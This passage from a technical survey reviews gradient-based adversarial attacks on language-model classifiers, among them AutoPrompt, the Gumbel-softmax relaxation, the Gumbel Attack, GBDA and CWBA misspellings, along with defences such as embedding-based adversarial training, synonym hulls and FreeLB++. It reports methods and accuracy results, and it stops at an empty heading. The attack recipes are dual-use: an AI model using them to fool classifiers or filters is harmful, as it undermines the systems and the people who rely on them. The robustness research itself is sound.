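In *AUTOPROMPT*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) also used one phrase for many inputs, but they searched for a phrase that makes a model answer correctly. They wanted to find out what BERT and RoBERTa had learned in pre-training, without any fine-tuning. Both models can fill in a missing word, so a task has to be written as a sentence with a blank. People had written such prompts by hand, but awkward wording may make a model fail even if it has the relevant knowledge.

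AutoPrompt adds a few trigger tokens and a blank to each input. For sentiment, it also needs a set of words $V_y$ that count as each answer, and it adds up the probabilities the model gives them:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) = \sum_{w \in V_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x_{\text{prompt}}).$$

Shin and colleagues found these words automatically with a small classifier. *Marvelous* was one of the words for a positive review, and *worse* was one for a negative review. For each trigger position, the search then makes a shortlist of $k$ tokens:

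$$V_{\text{cand}} = \operatorname*{top\text{-}k}_{w \in V} \big[ e_w \cdot \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) \big].$$

The gradient is taken with respect to the current trigger token's embedding. The formula omits that embedding because subtracting it would change every candidate's score by the same amount. Another $k$ forward passes on a separate batch give the true probabilities, and the search keeps the best token in the prompt. Wallace and colleagues had used the same search for attacks, with the opposite sign on the objective.

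The results on SST-2, a version of the movie-review task, show how much the wording matters.

| Model | Handwritten prompt | AutoPrompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2% | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| RoBERTa | 85.2% | 91.4% | 96.7% |

RoBERTa's best prompt put "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. The phrase is as unreadable as the attack triggers, but it helps the model.

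RoBERTa reached 69.3% accuracy with AutoPrompt on a balanced test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would give 33.3%, and a fine-tuned BERT scored 84.0%. Shin and colleagues also tried paraphrase detection and RTE in early experiments, where neither handwritten prompts nor AutoPrompt did much better than chance.

To test factual knowledge, AutoPrompt used LAMA, a set of statements such as "Obama was born in" followed by a blank. BERT's first guess was right 43.3% of the time with AutoPrompt's prompts, compared with 31.1% for handwritten prompts and 34.1% for the best single prompts from an earlier automatic method. The effect varied by type of fact, with accuracy rising from 0.75% to 55.42% for musicians' genres but falling from 73.93% to 40.17% for capital cities.

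Shin and colleagues treat these scores as a lower bound on the factual knowledge stored in the model, since the prompt adds no parameters. But the search used up to 1,000 known facts of each type, and information from those facts can end up in the prompt. To keep common answers out of the prompt, they banned proper nouns and words that appeared as answers in the training facts. Even so, they found that with unbalanced data the prompts often just made the most common answer more likely. This could explain some of the gain on genres, because guessing a popular genre is often right.

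Shin and colleagues also tested whether BERT took facts from the text it was given or relied on what it had learned in training. They gave it a sentence that stated a fact and asked it to fill in a blank with that fact. BERT was right 90.73% of the time, compared with 57.95% for a 2017 model trained for the task. They then replaced the facts with false ones, for example changing an actor's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire. BERT's accuracy fell to 56.43%, while the older model's barely changed, at 58.81%. Much of BERT's advantage had therefore come from facts it had learned in training.

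Shin and colleagues call AutoPrompt "sometimes brittle" and blame the greedy search, which changes one token at a time in a very large space of possible phrases. Cardoso and colleagues saw the same weakness in greedy coordinate gradient, where runs that started from the same prompt often ended with very different results because each early swap limited which later swaps would help.

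## Optimising a probability distribution over tokens

HotFlip and its successors change one token at a time, so each early choice limits the later ones. A relaxation gives each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which lets an attacker adjust all positions at once.

### Feeding the model a weighted average

Suppose position $i$ holds a probability vector $\pi_i$, with an entry $\pi_{ij}$ for each token $j$. The model receives the average of all token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities:

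$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{|V|} \pi_{ij}\, e_j .$$

If one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, the mixture is the ordinary embedding of one token. Any other mixture is usually unrealisable. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\pi_{ij}$ is $e_j \cdot g_i$, the same dot product that HotFlip uses to rank token flips, but with the gradient $g_i$ taken at the mixed embedding. The relaxation uses this derivative to shift a little probability between tokens, then computes a new gradient, so it doesn't rely on one estimate for the whole distance between two words.

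### A mixture can have a very different loss from its words

The loss of a mixture may be a poor guide to the losses of the real tokens in it. In the four-word classifier, an equal mixture of *good* and *table* has the embedding (1.1, −0.25) and a score of 1.95. Its loss for the label "favourable" is 0.13, whereas the losses of the two words are 0.31 and 1.78, which average 1.05. An attacker seeking a high loss would conclude that the mixture is useless, even though half the tokens drawn from it would be *table*, which changes the prediction.

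The error can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to output "favourable" and tries an equal mixture of *decent* and *table*. The mixture's embedding, (1, −0.05), scores 1.99, so the attack appears to succeed. But the classifier gives *decent* a score of −1.64 and *table* a score of −1.60, so any token drawn from the mixture fails.

Both errors occur because the score falls as $y$ moves away from zero in either direction, and averaging a word with positive $y$ and a word with negative $y$ cancels their $y$ values. The mixture's score in this classifier is therefore never lower than the average score of its words. A real network curves in different directions in different places, so the mixture's loss can be too high or too low.

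### Gumbel-softmax

One remedy is to feed the model mixtures close to single tokens. The method comes from general machine learning research on training networks that make discrete random choices internally. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, developed it independently.

It starts from an exact way to draw a token at random. Give each token $j$ a real number $\theta_j$, so that its probability is the softmax $\pi_j = e^{\theta_j} / \sum_k e^{\theta_k}$. Draw a number $u_j$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each token, and turn it into Gumbel noise, $g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$. The token with the largest $\theta_j + g_j$ is then a random draw with exactly the probabilities $\pi$. But picking the largest value gives no useful gradient, because a small change in $\theta$ usually leaves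 the winner the same. Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with a softmax:

$$\tilde\pi_j = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_j + g_j)/T\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\theta_k + g_k)/T\big)} .$$

The temperature $T$ controls how evenly each draw spreads its weight across tokens. When $T$ is near zero, almost all the weight goes to one token, and at high temperatures the weights are nearly equal. Maddison and colleagues prove that choosing the token with the largest weight in a draw gives token $j$ with probability $\pi_j$ at any temperature.

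The table applies this to *good* and *table* with equal probabilities. It shows the average loss over relaxed draws and the share of draws in which both words have at least 1% of the weight.

| Temperature | Average loss | Draws with at least 1% of each word |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 23% |
| Real words only | 1.05 | 0% |

Lowering the temperature closes most of the gap. Noise also helps the search. Without noise, an attacker who starts at *good* and adds a little of *table* sees the loss fall and would give up on *table*. With noise, some draws consist mostly of *table*, and adding more of it to those draws raises the loss.

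Low temperatures make the gradient less reliable. With two tokens, the derivative of one token's weight $w$ with respect to its $\theta$ is $w(1-w)/T$. It is near zero when one token has nearly all the weight, and very large in the few draws where the weights are balanced. At a temperature of 0.1, about a quarter of the draws supply almost all of the gradient, so an attacker needs more draws to get a steady average. Jang and colleagues describe the same trade-off and usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Maddison and colleagues used fixed temperatures and did not find it important to lower them gradually.

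Maddison and colleagues found that when the temperature was too high, the relaxed network could learn to rely on values between the discrete options, and then did worse once they made its choices discrete. They call this drop in performance an integrality gap. As a cautious guideline for $n$ options, they suggest a temperature of at most $1/(n-1)$, which guarantees that the distribution of draws has no peak at a mixture of options. For a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, that would be about 0.00003, low enough to leave almost every draw without a usable gradient. They add that the best value has to be found by experiment.

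Some methods avoid giving the model mixtures. The straight-through version rounds each draw to a single token before passing it to the model, but computes the gradient as if the model had received the mixture. The loss is therefore that of a real input, but the gradient does not exactly match it. The score-function estimator instead raises the probability of draws that do well. Its gradient estimates are correct on average but very noisy.

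Jang and colleagues tested Gumbel-softmax, its straight-through version and the score-function estimator on a network that predicted the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. With ten-way discrete choices, the losses were 59.0, 59.7 and 73.1 respectively. Maddison and colleagues found that their relaxation sometimes did better and sometimes worse than stronger score-function methods. Neither group tested a choice among tens of thousands of tokens, which an attack on text requires.

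### The Gumbel Attack trains a network to propose changes

The Gumbel Attack, from *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), was an early use of the relaxation against text classifiers. It trains one neural network to choose which positions to change and a second to choose the replacements, then applies both to new texts without optimising each text separately.

During training, the second network outputs a probability for every allowed replacement. Gumbel-softmax turns these probabilities into a mixture of embeddings, which replaces the original word's embedding in the classifier's input. The gradient of the classifier's output flows back through the mixture to update the network. At attack time, the first network ranks the positions, and the second supplies its single most probable word, rather than a mixture, for each of the top $k$. The attack makes no further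 calls to the classifier, so it doesn't check whether the resulting text fools it.

The Greedy Attack, from the same paper, instead masks each word in turn to see how much the prediction depends on it, then tries every allowed replacement at the most important positions. Changing two words in an IMDB review of average length, with 500 candidate words, takes about 1,300 runs of the classifier.

This checking made the Greedy Attack much stronger. On IMDB, changing two words per review lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 75% with the Greedy Attack and by 25% with the Gumbel Attack. On a set of questions from Yahoo! Answers, the Gumbel Attack did worse than a method that picked words by the size of their gradient and replaced them using the sign-matching rule of Papernot and colleagues, but it was the fastest attack tested, even counting its training time. The Gumbel Attack's changes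 also worked about as well on new classifiers with a different structure, while the Greedy Attack was somewhat weaker on new IMDB classifiers.

Yang and colleagues also had trouble with the noisy gradient. On IMDB, their smallest dataset, the variance was too high with Gumbel-softmax alone, so they first had to train the second network using the Greedy Attack's objective on 1,000 reviews.

The replacements could be any of the 500 most common words, regardless of meaning. In one favourable review, the Greedy Attack changed *subtle* to the negative word *worst*. The changes still misled crowd workers much less than the classifier. On reviews that both attacks had altered successfully, the workers' accuracy fell by 10.5% for the Greedy Attack and 7.5% for the Gumbel Attack.

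### GBDA optimises each text directly

Guo and colleagues dropped the trained networks and optimised a separate distribution for every text. They described their method, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), as the "first general-purpose gradient-based adversarial attack against transformer models". The claim depends on the words "general-purpose", because Wallace and colleagues had already used gradients to attack GPT-2, a transformer, in 2019. They searched for a conspicuous phrase to add to any input, while GBDA is designed to rewrite a given text and keep its meaning.

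For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, GBDA stores an $n \times |V|$ matrix $\Theta$, with one row per position. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 30,000, the matrix has six million numbers, although most successful attacks change only a few tokens. Guo and colleagues list this as a weakness.

All entries start at 0 except those for the original tokens, which start at 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 30,000, a value of 12 gives the original token a probability of 84%, and a value of 15 gives it 99%. The search therefore begins close to the original text, but even at 15, each draw would replace about two tokens of a 200-token text at random.

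The first part of the objective is a margin loss. Let $\phi_k$ be the classifier's raw score for class $k$, before the softmax, and let $y$ be the correct class. The loss is

$$\ell = \max\Big(\phi_y - \max_{k \neq y} \phi_k + \kappa,\; 0\Big).$$

The attacker minimises this loss, unlike the losses in earlier examples. It reaches zero when some wrong class leads the correct one by at least $\kappa$, after which distorting the text further cannot reduce it. Guo and colleagues chose $\kappa$ from 3, 5 and 10. Requiring this margin also leaves some room for error when real tokens replace the mixtures.

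The second part penalises text that a language model finds improbable. If $p_g(j \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the language model gives to token $j$ after the preceding mixtures, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{NLL}_g(\tilde\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{|V|} \tilde\pi_{ij} \,\log p_g\big(j \mid e(\tilde\pi_1), \dots, e(\tilde\pi_{i-1})\big).$$

For a text made of single tokens, this is its usual negative log-probability. The language model has to use the same tokens as the classifier, since both take the same mixtures as input. No suitable model existed for BERT, so Guo and colleagues trained one on Wikipedia text.

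The third part keeps the meaning close to the original. It uses BERTScore, which compares contextual embeddings, vectors that a transformer computes for each token from the whole sentence. Let $u_i$ be these vectors for the original text and $v_j$ for the altered one. The similarity is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \max_j \; u_i^\top v_j .$$

Each original token is matched with its most similar counterpart. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for rare words. The penalty is $\rho = 1 - R$.

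The complete objective averages over Gumbel-softmax draws $\tilde\pi$:

$$\min_\Theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\Big[\ell\big(e(\tilde\pi), y\big) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\, \mathrm{NLL}_g(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\, \rho(x, \tilde\pi)\Big].$$

Guo and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ to 1 and $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ between 20 and 200. They took 100 gradient steps with ten draws each, which needed forward and backward passes through all three models. An attack took about 20 seconds per text, about as long as BERT-Attack, which tries replacements suggested by BERT and uses only the classifier's outputs.

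### Sampling until a real text works

After the optimisation, GBDA replaces the mixtures with real tokens, drawing one for each position from the softmax of $\Theta$. It runs the classifier on the resulting text and redraws until the prediction is wrong or it has made 100 draws.

This step corrects much of the error in the relaxed loss, because the classifier now runs on actual text. It also lets the attack succeed even when most draws fail. If each draw has a 3% chance of fooling the classifier, the chance that at least one in 100 does so is 95%. Sampling requires extra runs of the classifier, and it can't help if the distribution contains no successful texts, as with the mixture of *decent* and *table* above.

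GBDA samples the token at each position independently, so a distribution split evenly between "New York" and "Los Angeles" would produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. The language-model penalty discourages such splits, but it can't link the choices at two positions.

The penalty's effect is visible in a news story about Turkey's talks on joining the European Union. With the penalty, the altered story changed "The European Commission" to "The eurozone Union" and said the talks were with Barcelona. Without it, the altered story contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". GPT-2 classified both versions as business news instead of world news.

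As with the triggers for GPT-2, the tokeniser can split the finished text into different tokens from the ones the attack chose. This happened to about 2% of GBDA's tokens. Guo and colleagues tokenised the text again before computing their results, so the reported accuracies include any failures this caused.

### Results on the attacked models

The white-box tests used 1,000 texts per task and three transformers: GPT-2, BERT and the multilingual model XLM. The table shows each classifier's accuracy before and after the attack. The number in brackets is the similarity between the original and altered texts, measured as the cosine between their vectors from a separate sentence encoder.

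| Dataset | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 99.2% to 5.2% (0.91) | 99.1% to 7.6% (0.80) | 99.2% to 7.1% (0.80) |
| AG News | 94.8% to 6.6% (0.90) | 94.4% to 5.4% (0.87) | 95.1% to 3.5% (0.80) |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% to 2.9% (0.94) | 96.3% to 3.4% (0.93) | 97.3% to 4.4% (0.94) |
| IMDB | 93.8% to 7.6% (0.98) | 87.6% to 0.1% (0.97) | 93.0% to 1.8% (0.96) |

These figures come from the conference version of November 2021. In that year's preprint, Guo and colleagues had reported BERT's accuracy on AG News after the attack as 2.5%, with a similarity of 0.82. The difference is small, but both sets of figures are in circulation.

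On MNLI, changing the hypothesis lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.6% to 5.5%. Changing only the premise, the first sentence of each pair, lowered it to 11.3%.

The attack clearly changes predictions, but it is less certain that the correct answer stays the same, and a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that it does. One MNLI premise says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official limits where these are available. The hypothesis "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water" contradicts it. GBDA changed *no* to *varying*, and the model classified the new hypothesis as following from the premise. Guo and colleagues list this as a success, but the model's new answer seems reasonable. Long reviews also get high similarity scores fairly easily, since a few changed words are a small part of the text.

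### Can people spot the changes?

Guo and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of Yelp review snippets, one unaltered and one altered, and gave them ten seconds per pair to pick the altered one. They were right 76.06% of the time for GBDA and 78.04% for BAE, another attack, which takes its replacements from BERT. Guessing would give 50%. If workers guessed whenever they noticed nothing, they recognised GBDA's changes in about half of the pairs.

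The alterations are therefore far from imperceptible. With just over 3,000 samples in total, GBDA's two-point advantage over BAE could be due to chance. GBDA did lower BERT's accuracy on Yelp to less than 5%, compared with 12.0% for BAE, but it used the model's gradients and BAE did not. Workers weren't asked whether the altered reviews still expressed the same opinion, so the study can't show how many were genuine adversarial examples.

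### Trying the same distribution on other models

Once GBDA has a distribution, an attacker can draw any number of texts from it and try them on a model whose parameters are secret. Guo and colleagues optimised distributions on GPT-2 and tested up to 1,000 draws from each on BERT. This needs only BERT's predicted label. TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms, and the other attacks they compared it with also need BERT's confidence scores.

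| Attack on BERT | AG News accuracy | Similarity | Runs of BERT | IMDB accuracy | Similarity | Runs of BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | | | 93.0% | | |
| GBDA, from GPT-2 | 8.8% | 0.69 | 107 | 8.5% | 0.92 | 116 |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 0.63 | 213 | 11.4% | 0.86 | 454 |
| TextFooler | 12.6% | 0.57 | 357 | 13.6% | 0.86 | 1,134 |
| BAE | 13.0% | 0.75 | 419 | 24.0% | 0.95 | 592 |

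GBDA lowered accuracy the most, and BAE kept the texts closest to the originals. The comparison slightly favours GBDA, because the attacker needs a GPT-2 classifier trained on the same data as the target, and the table leaves out the runs of GPT-2. GBDA also didn't always need fewer queries. When changing MNLI premises, it needed 133 on average, while BERT-Attack needed 44.

Transfer also requires larger changes. On AG News, the similarity fell from 0.80 in the white-box attack on BERT to 0.69 in the transfer attack. Weakening the similarity penalty made the texts work on other models after fewer tries, so an attacker can succeed sooner by preserving less of the original meaning. The same GPT-2 distributions lowered accuracy on IMDB to 13.1% for ALBERT, 17.4% for RoBERTa and 12.1% for XLNet, another pre-trained transformer.

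Guo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the task but lacks the training data. They optimised attacks on classifiers trained on IMDB and used them against classifiers trained on Yelp. BERT's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 19.3% when the attacks were optimised on another BERT model, and to 26.1% when they were optimised on GPT-2. In the other direction, from Yelp to IMDB, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 15.4% with attacks optimised on BERT and to 11.1% with attacks optimised on GPT-2.

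All of these targets are classifiers with a few fixed labels. GBDA later did much worse against chat models, where an attacker has to get the model to produce a whole sentence. It also can't insert or delete tokens, since the matrix has a fixed number of rows.

### Small misspellings from pieces of words

*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) used the same relaxation to make misspellings. A transformer that takes subwords as input has no gradient for individual characters, so HotFlip's letter changes don't apply to it directly. The paper's method, CWBA, picks the words with the largest gradients and splits each into at least three pieces. It keeps the first and last pieces and optimises a distribution over replacements for the middle.

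Two penalties keep the new piece similar to the old one. One compares their lengths, and the other uses an image-recognition network to compare pictures of them in Helvetica. The second penalty favours swaps such as the digit 0 for the letter *o*. In one news story, *economy* became *econ0my*.

CWBA also addresses the gap between mixtures and tokens during the optimisation. It adds the loss of the mixture to the loss of the single most probable token:

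$$\ell_{\text{adv}} = \ell\big(e(\tilde\pi)\big) + \lambda\, \ell\big(e(\hat\pi)\big),$$

where $\hat\pi$ puts all the weight on the largest entry of $\tilde\pi$. The first term explores many tokens at once, and the second checks the one that the attack would currently use. Liu and colleagues tested the method without several of its other components but not without this term, so its contribution is unknown.

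On AG News, CWBA lowered BERT's accuracy to 3.2% and GBDA lowered it to 3.5%, but CWBA made an average of 17.3 character edits per text, compared with 76.3 for GBDA. DeepWordBug, an older attack that misspells words without using gradients, made 23.4 edits and left accuracy at 23.7%.

Misspelled words often split into unexpected tokens. After CWBA's changes, 31.2% of the words produced different tokens from the ones it had chosen, but only 3% of attacks failed for this reason. Human judges found most of the altered words and could correct more than 80% of them, but their accuracy on AG News still fell from 90.3% to 80.8%. In HotFlip's test, readers' accuracy fell by only about two points, although the two studies used different texts and judges.

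## Whether training on embeddings protects against altered text

Adversarial training on embeddings is an obvious defence to try against attacks such as HotFlip and GBDA, although Miyato and colleagues never proposed it as one. Whether it works depends on what "robust" means, which researchers have used for three different properties. A model is stable if moving a text's embeddings by any vector up to a set size leaves its prediction unchanged. It resists an attack if a particular program that searches through actual word or character swaps fails to change the prediction. It is certified on a text if someone has proved that no allowed swap changes the prediction, including swaps that a search might miss.

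Researchers usually measure resistance as accuracy under attack, the share of test texts that the model still gets right after an attack has searched for word swaps that cause an error. This can overstate the model's true accuracy against all allowed swaps, because a better search might find a swap that this one missed. Certified accuracy counts only the texts for which a proof shows that no allowed swap causes an error. It can understate the true figure, because the proof may fail even when no such swap exists. The true figure lies between the two measures if both allow the same swaps.

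Stability guarantees protection against a swap only if the stable region contains the new word's embedding. In the four-word classifier, training could make the model label every point within 0.2 of *good* as favourable and still leave *decent*, 0.45 away, misclassified. The budgets that worked best for Miyato and colleagues were also too small to reach another word. Their method therefore isn't guaranteed to prevent successful word swaps, but it might make them harder to find.

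### HotFlip's comparison

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this by training their character-level news classifier in four ways and attacking each version with HotFlip on the full test set of 7,600 stories.

| Training | Error on unaltered stories | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Flips found without gradients | 8.60% | 95.63% |
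| Flips chosen by gradient | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on embeddings gave some protection, since the attack failed on about 13% of stories instead of 2%. Training on real flips chosen by gradient gave much more, though the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Error on unaltered stories differed little. The largest improvement over the ordinary classifier was about 47 stories, which could be chance.

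The comparison favours the last method, because the test attack made the same kind of change that this classifier had seen in training. To save time, training applied all the best flips at once after a single backward pass, while the test used a beam search, which is stronger. But both used only flips, so the results don't show how well any of the classifiers would handle insertions, deletions or swapped words. Ebrahimi and colleagues also had to adapt the embedding method, which Miyato and colleagues had designed for words, to character embeddings, and it might have done better with a different budget.

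Training on real swaps can also make a classifier more vulnerable. Xu and colleagues used word-level HotFlip to create one altered version of each training review and added these to a sentiment classifier's training data. Under a new HotFlip attack, its accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 75.3% for the undefended classifier. They suspected that the altered reviews were so poor that they mostly added noise. HotFlip turned "hard to deal with" into "ginko to deal with", for example. Another possible reason is that Xu and colleagues generated their examples only once, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues kept generating new ones as the classifier changed.

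### How much an attack can miss

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) checked how reliable accuracy under HotFlip was. They allowed up to three typos in each short SST review, each replacing a character with one particular neighbour on the keyboard. This left at most about 1.4 million variants of a review, few enough to try them all.

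| Training | Unaltered reviews | Under HotFlip | Every variant tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| HotFlip's typos | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

About half of the reviews still had a damaging variant that HotFlip had missed, even though training on HotFlip's typos appeared to have almost solved the problem. In one review, changing *seen* to *sern* in "you've seen them a million times" flipped the prediction from negative to positive. The training had made the classifier much more resistant to HotFlip's search than to typos in general. The last row of the table uses a method that covers all the variants at once, which the section on interval bounds below explains.

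The gap was much smaller when Huang and colleagues allowed synonym swaps, with at most 5,136 variants per review. A model trained on HotFlip's swaps was 76.8% accurate under HotFlip and 74.6% accurate when every variant was tried. Accuracy under attack is a reasonable guide to worst-case accuracy only when there are few possible changes.

### Regions built from synonyms

If the ball around a word is the wrong shape, a defender can choose a region that always contains the likely substitutes. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used the convex hull of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of those embeddings, like GBDA's mixtures but restricted to a handful of words. The hull's corners are embeddings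 of real words, so a classifier that is right everywhere in the hulls is also right after any combination of allowed swaps.

Zhou and colleagues drew the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which can be set to favour points near a single word or near the middle of the hull. They then used gradient steps on the weights to look for points in the same hull where the model did worse, and trained on the points they passed through. To classify a new text, they averaged the predictions for 16 random versions of it.

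This averaging is a problem when an attacker has already replaced *good* with *decent*, because the defender then samples around *decent*, whose synonyms may not be synonyms of *good*. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on a larger hull that also included the synonyms of each synonym. Without this enlargement, accuracy on IMDB under their strongest attack fell by 45 points from 75.4%. Removing the gradient steps instead lowered accuracy by 34.6 points, and removing the averaging lowered it by 9.4 points.

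Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, kept the hull but dealt with a familiar problem, that a mixture can have a very different loss from the words in it. Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), searches for the mixtures that do most damage while penalising evenly spread weights:

$$\max_{w} \; L(w) - \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(w_i), \qquad H(w_i) = -\sum_j w_{ij} \log w_{ij}.$$

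Here $w_i$ holds the weights at position $i$ of a text with $n$ words, $L$ is the loss, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The entropy $H$ is zero when all the weight is on one word, so the penalty pushes the search towards real substitutions. For a convolutional network on IMDB, setting $\alpha$ to 10 instead of 0 raised accuracy under one attack from 61.6% to 75.7%.

Dong and colleagues also compared the hull with the other approaches. The table gives their results for an LSTM on IMDB. The genetic attack keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly changes and combines them, while PWWS replaces words in order of their influence on the prediction. Both attacks choose replacements from a fixed list of synonyms.

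| Training | Unaltered reviews | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Ball around each word | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| HotFlip's word swaps | 83.2% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| Interval bounds | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Hull with entropy penalty | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

The ball is the method of Miyato and colleagues with a separate budget for each word, and the table shows its best result for budgets between 0.1 and 1. As in HotFlip's experiment, the ball helped a little, and training on real swaps helped far more. The benefit of real swaps varies between studies, however. Zhou and colleagues also trained an LSTM on gradient-chosen swaps, and its accuracy under a genetic attack was only 56.6%.

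Much of the hull's benefit seems to be in the embeddings themselves. A mixture passes gradients back to every synonym in it, so training can move them all together, whereas perturbing one word's embedding updates only that word. Dong and colleagues froze the embeddings from a hull-trained model and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with standard GloVe embeddings.

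Training on the hull was less successful with BERT. It raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.2% to 77.5%. The hull-trained BERT was less accurate than the hull-trained LSTM on both measures.

In all these experiments the defender knew the attacker's synonym list. A real attacker is free to use a different one.

### A benchmark with separate synonym lists

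Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, removed this advantage. They trained BERT with eleven defences and attacked it with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. Defences that needed synonyms took them from GloVe embeddings, while the attacks generally used counter-fitted embeddings. An attack could change up to 30% of the words in an AG News story and 10% in an IMDB review, and the altered text had to stay similar to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder.

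The main surprise was how well embedding perturbations worked when they were allowed to be larger. Li and colleagues removed FreeLB's limit on the length of a perturbation, took more steps, and called the result FreeLB++. With $t$ steps of length $\alpha$, a perturbation can be at most $t\alpha$ long, so the number of steps now controls its maximum length.

The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts, then under TextFooler, then under BERT-Attack. SAFER averages predictions over copies of the text with random synonym swaps, and RanMASK does the same with randomly masked words.

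| Training | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 / 19.1 / 27.2 | 92.1 / 10.3 / 5.8 |
| Added attack examples | 94.4 / 38.6 / 42.9 | 91.9 / 19.0 / 7.4 |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7 / 24.8 / 39.4 | 93.2 / 26.0 / 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 / 31.6 / 43.9 | 93.0 / 29.4 / 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 / 51.5 / 41.8 | 93.2 / 45.3 / 39.9 |
| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 93.9 / 28.7 / 42.4 | 90.4 / 28.0 / 27.0 |
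| ASCC | 92.3 / 28.2 / 32.7 | 87.8 / 19.4 / 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 / 31.8 / 39.3 | 91.5 / 39.5 / 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 / 37.9 / 49.5 | 92.3 / 22.0 / 36.0 |

Even ordinary FreeLB roughly tripled accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, and FreeLB++ was clearly the best defence against TextFooler on both datasets. But against BERT-Attack on AG News, RanMASK was nearly eight points better, and ordinary FreeLB did about as well. On IMDB, FreeLB++ and SAFER were practically level against BERT-Attack. The figures under attack come from 1,000 texts, so differences of one or two points could be chance.

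Separate experiments on AG News varied only the budget. Raising FreeLB's budget from 0.01 to 0.1 and then 1 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 36.1% and 45.8%. Accuracy under BERT-Attack showed no clear trend (43.6%, 40.0% and 42.5%). With PGD training, accuracy improved under both attacks, from 21.8% to 45.2% under TextFooler and from 31.5% to 45.3% under BERT-Attack. A budget of 1 gave the same results as no limit, because the steps never made the perturbation that large.

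Accuracy on unaltered texts peaked at five steps for both methods. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at ten for PGD without a budget, and then declined. Li and colleagues suggest that too many steps produce perturbed texts that no longer resemble the originals, so the model trains on examples unlike the texts it will be given.

These results also test the earlier suggestion that clean accuracy rises only because researchers choose small budgets. FreeLB++ used budgets large enough to meaningfully hinder an attacker, and its accuracy on unaltered texts was still higher than the ordinary model's on both datasets. The loss of clean accuracy seen with images did not appear here, but the attacks still reduced accuracy by about half, so the budgets may have been too small for that loss to appear.

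The synonym-based methods depended heavily on having the attacker's synonym list. When Li and colleagues gave them that list, accuracy on AG News under TextFooler rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for the Dirichlet method, from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC and from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER. All three were still less accurate than FreeLB++, which uses no synonym list.

This is hard to reconcile with the weak results for the ball in the comparison by Dong and colleagues. The main differences are that Li and colleagues used BERT instead of an LSTM, took many more gradient steps, and limited how many words an attack could change. No experiment here separates the effects of these differences. HotFlip's comparison and Dong's both seem to have tested a fairly weak form of embedding training.

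Li and colleagues tested three attacks, all guided by the model's confidence scores, and did not try a white-box attack. A defence can do well against such score-guided attacks just by hiding the scores. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6% when it reported the share of its random copies that voted for each class instead of averaging their scores. The votes were often nearly unanimous, so a single word swap rarely changed them and the attack had no signal to guide it. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the scores when testing a defence.

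### Interval bounds

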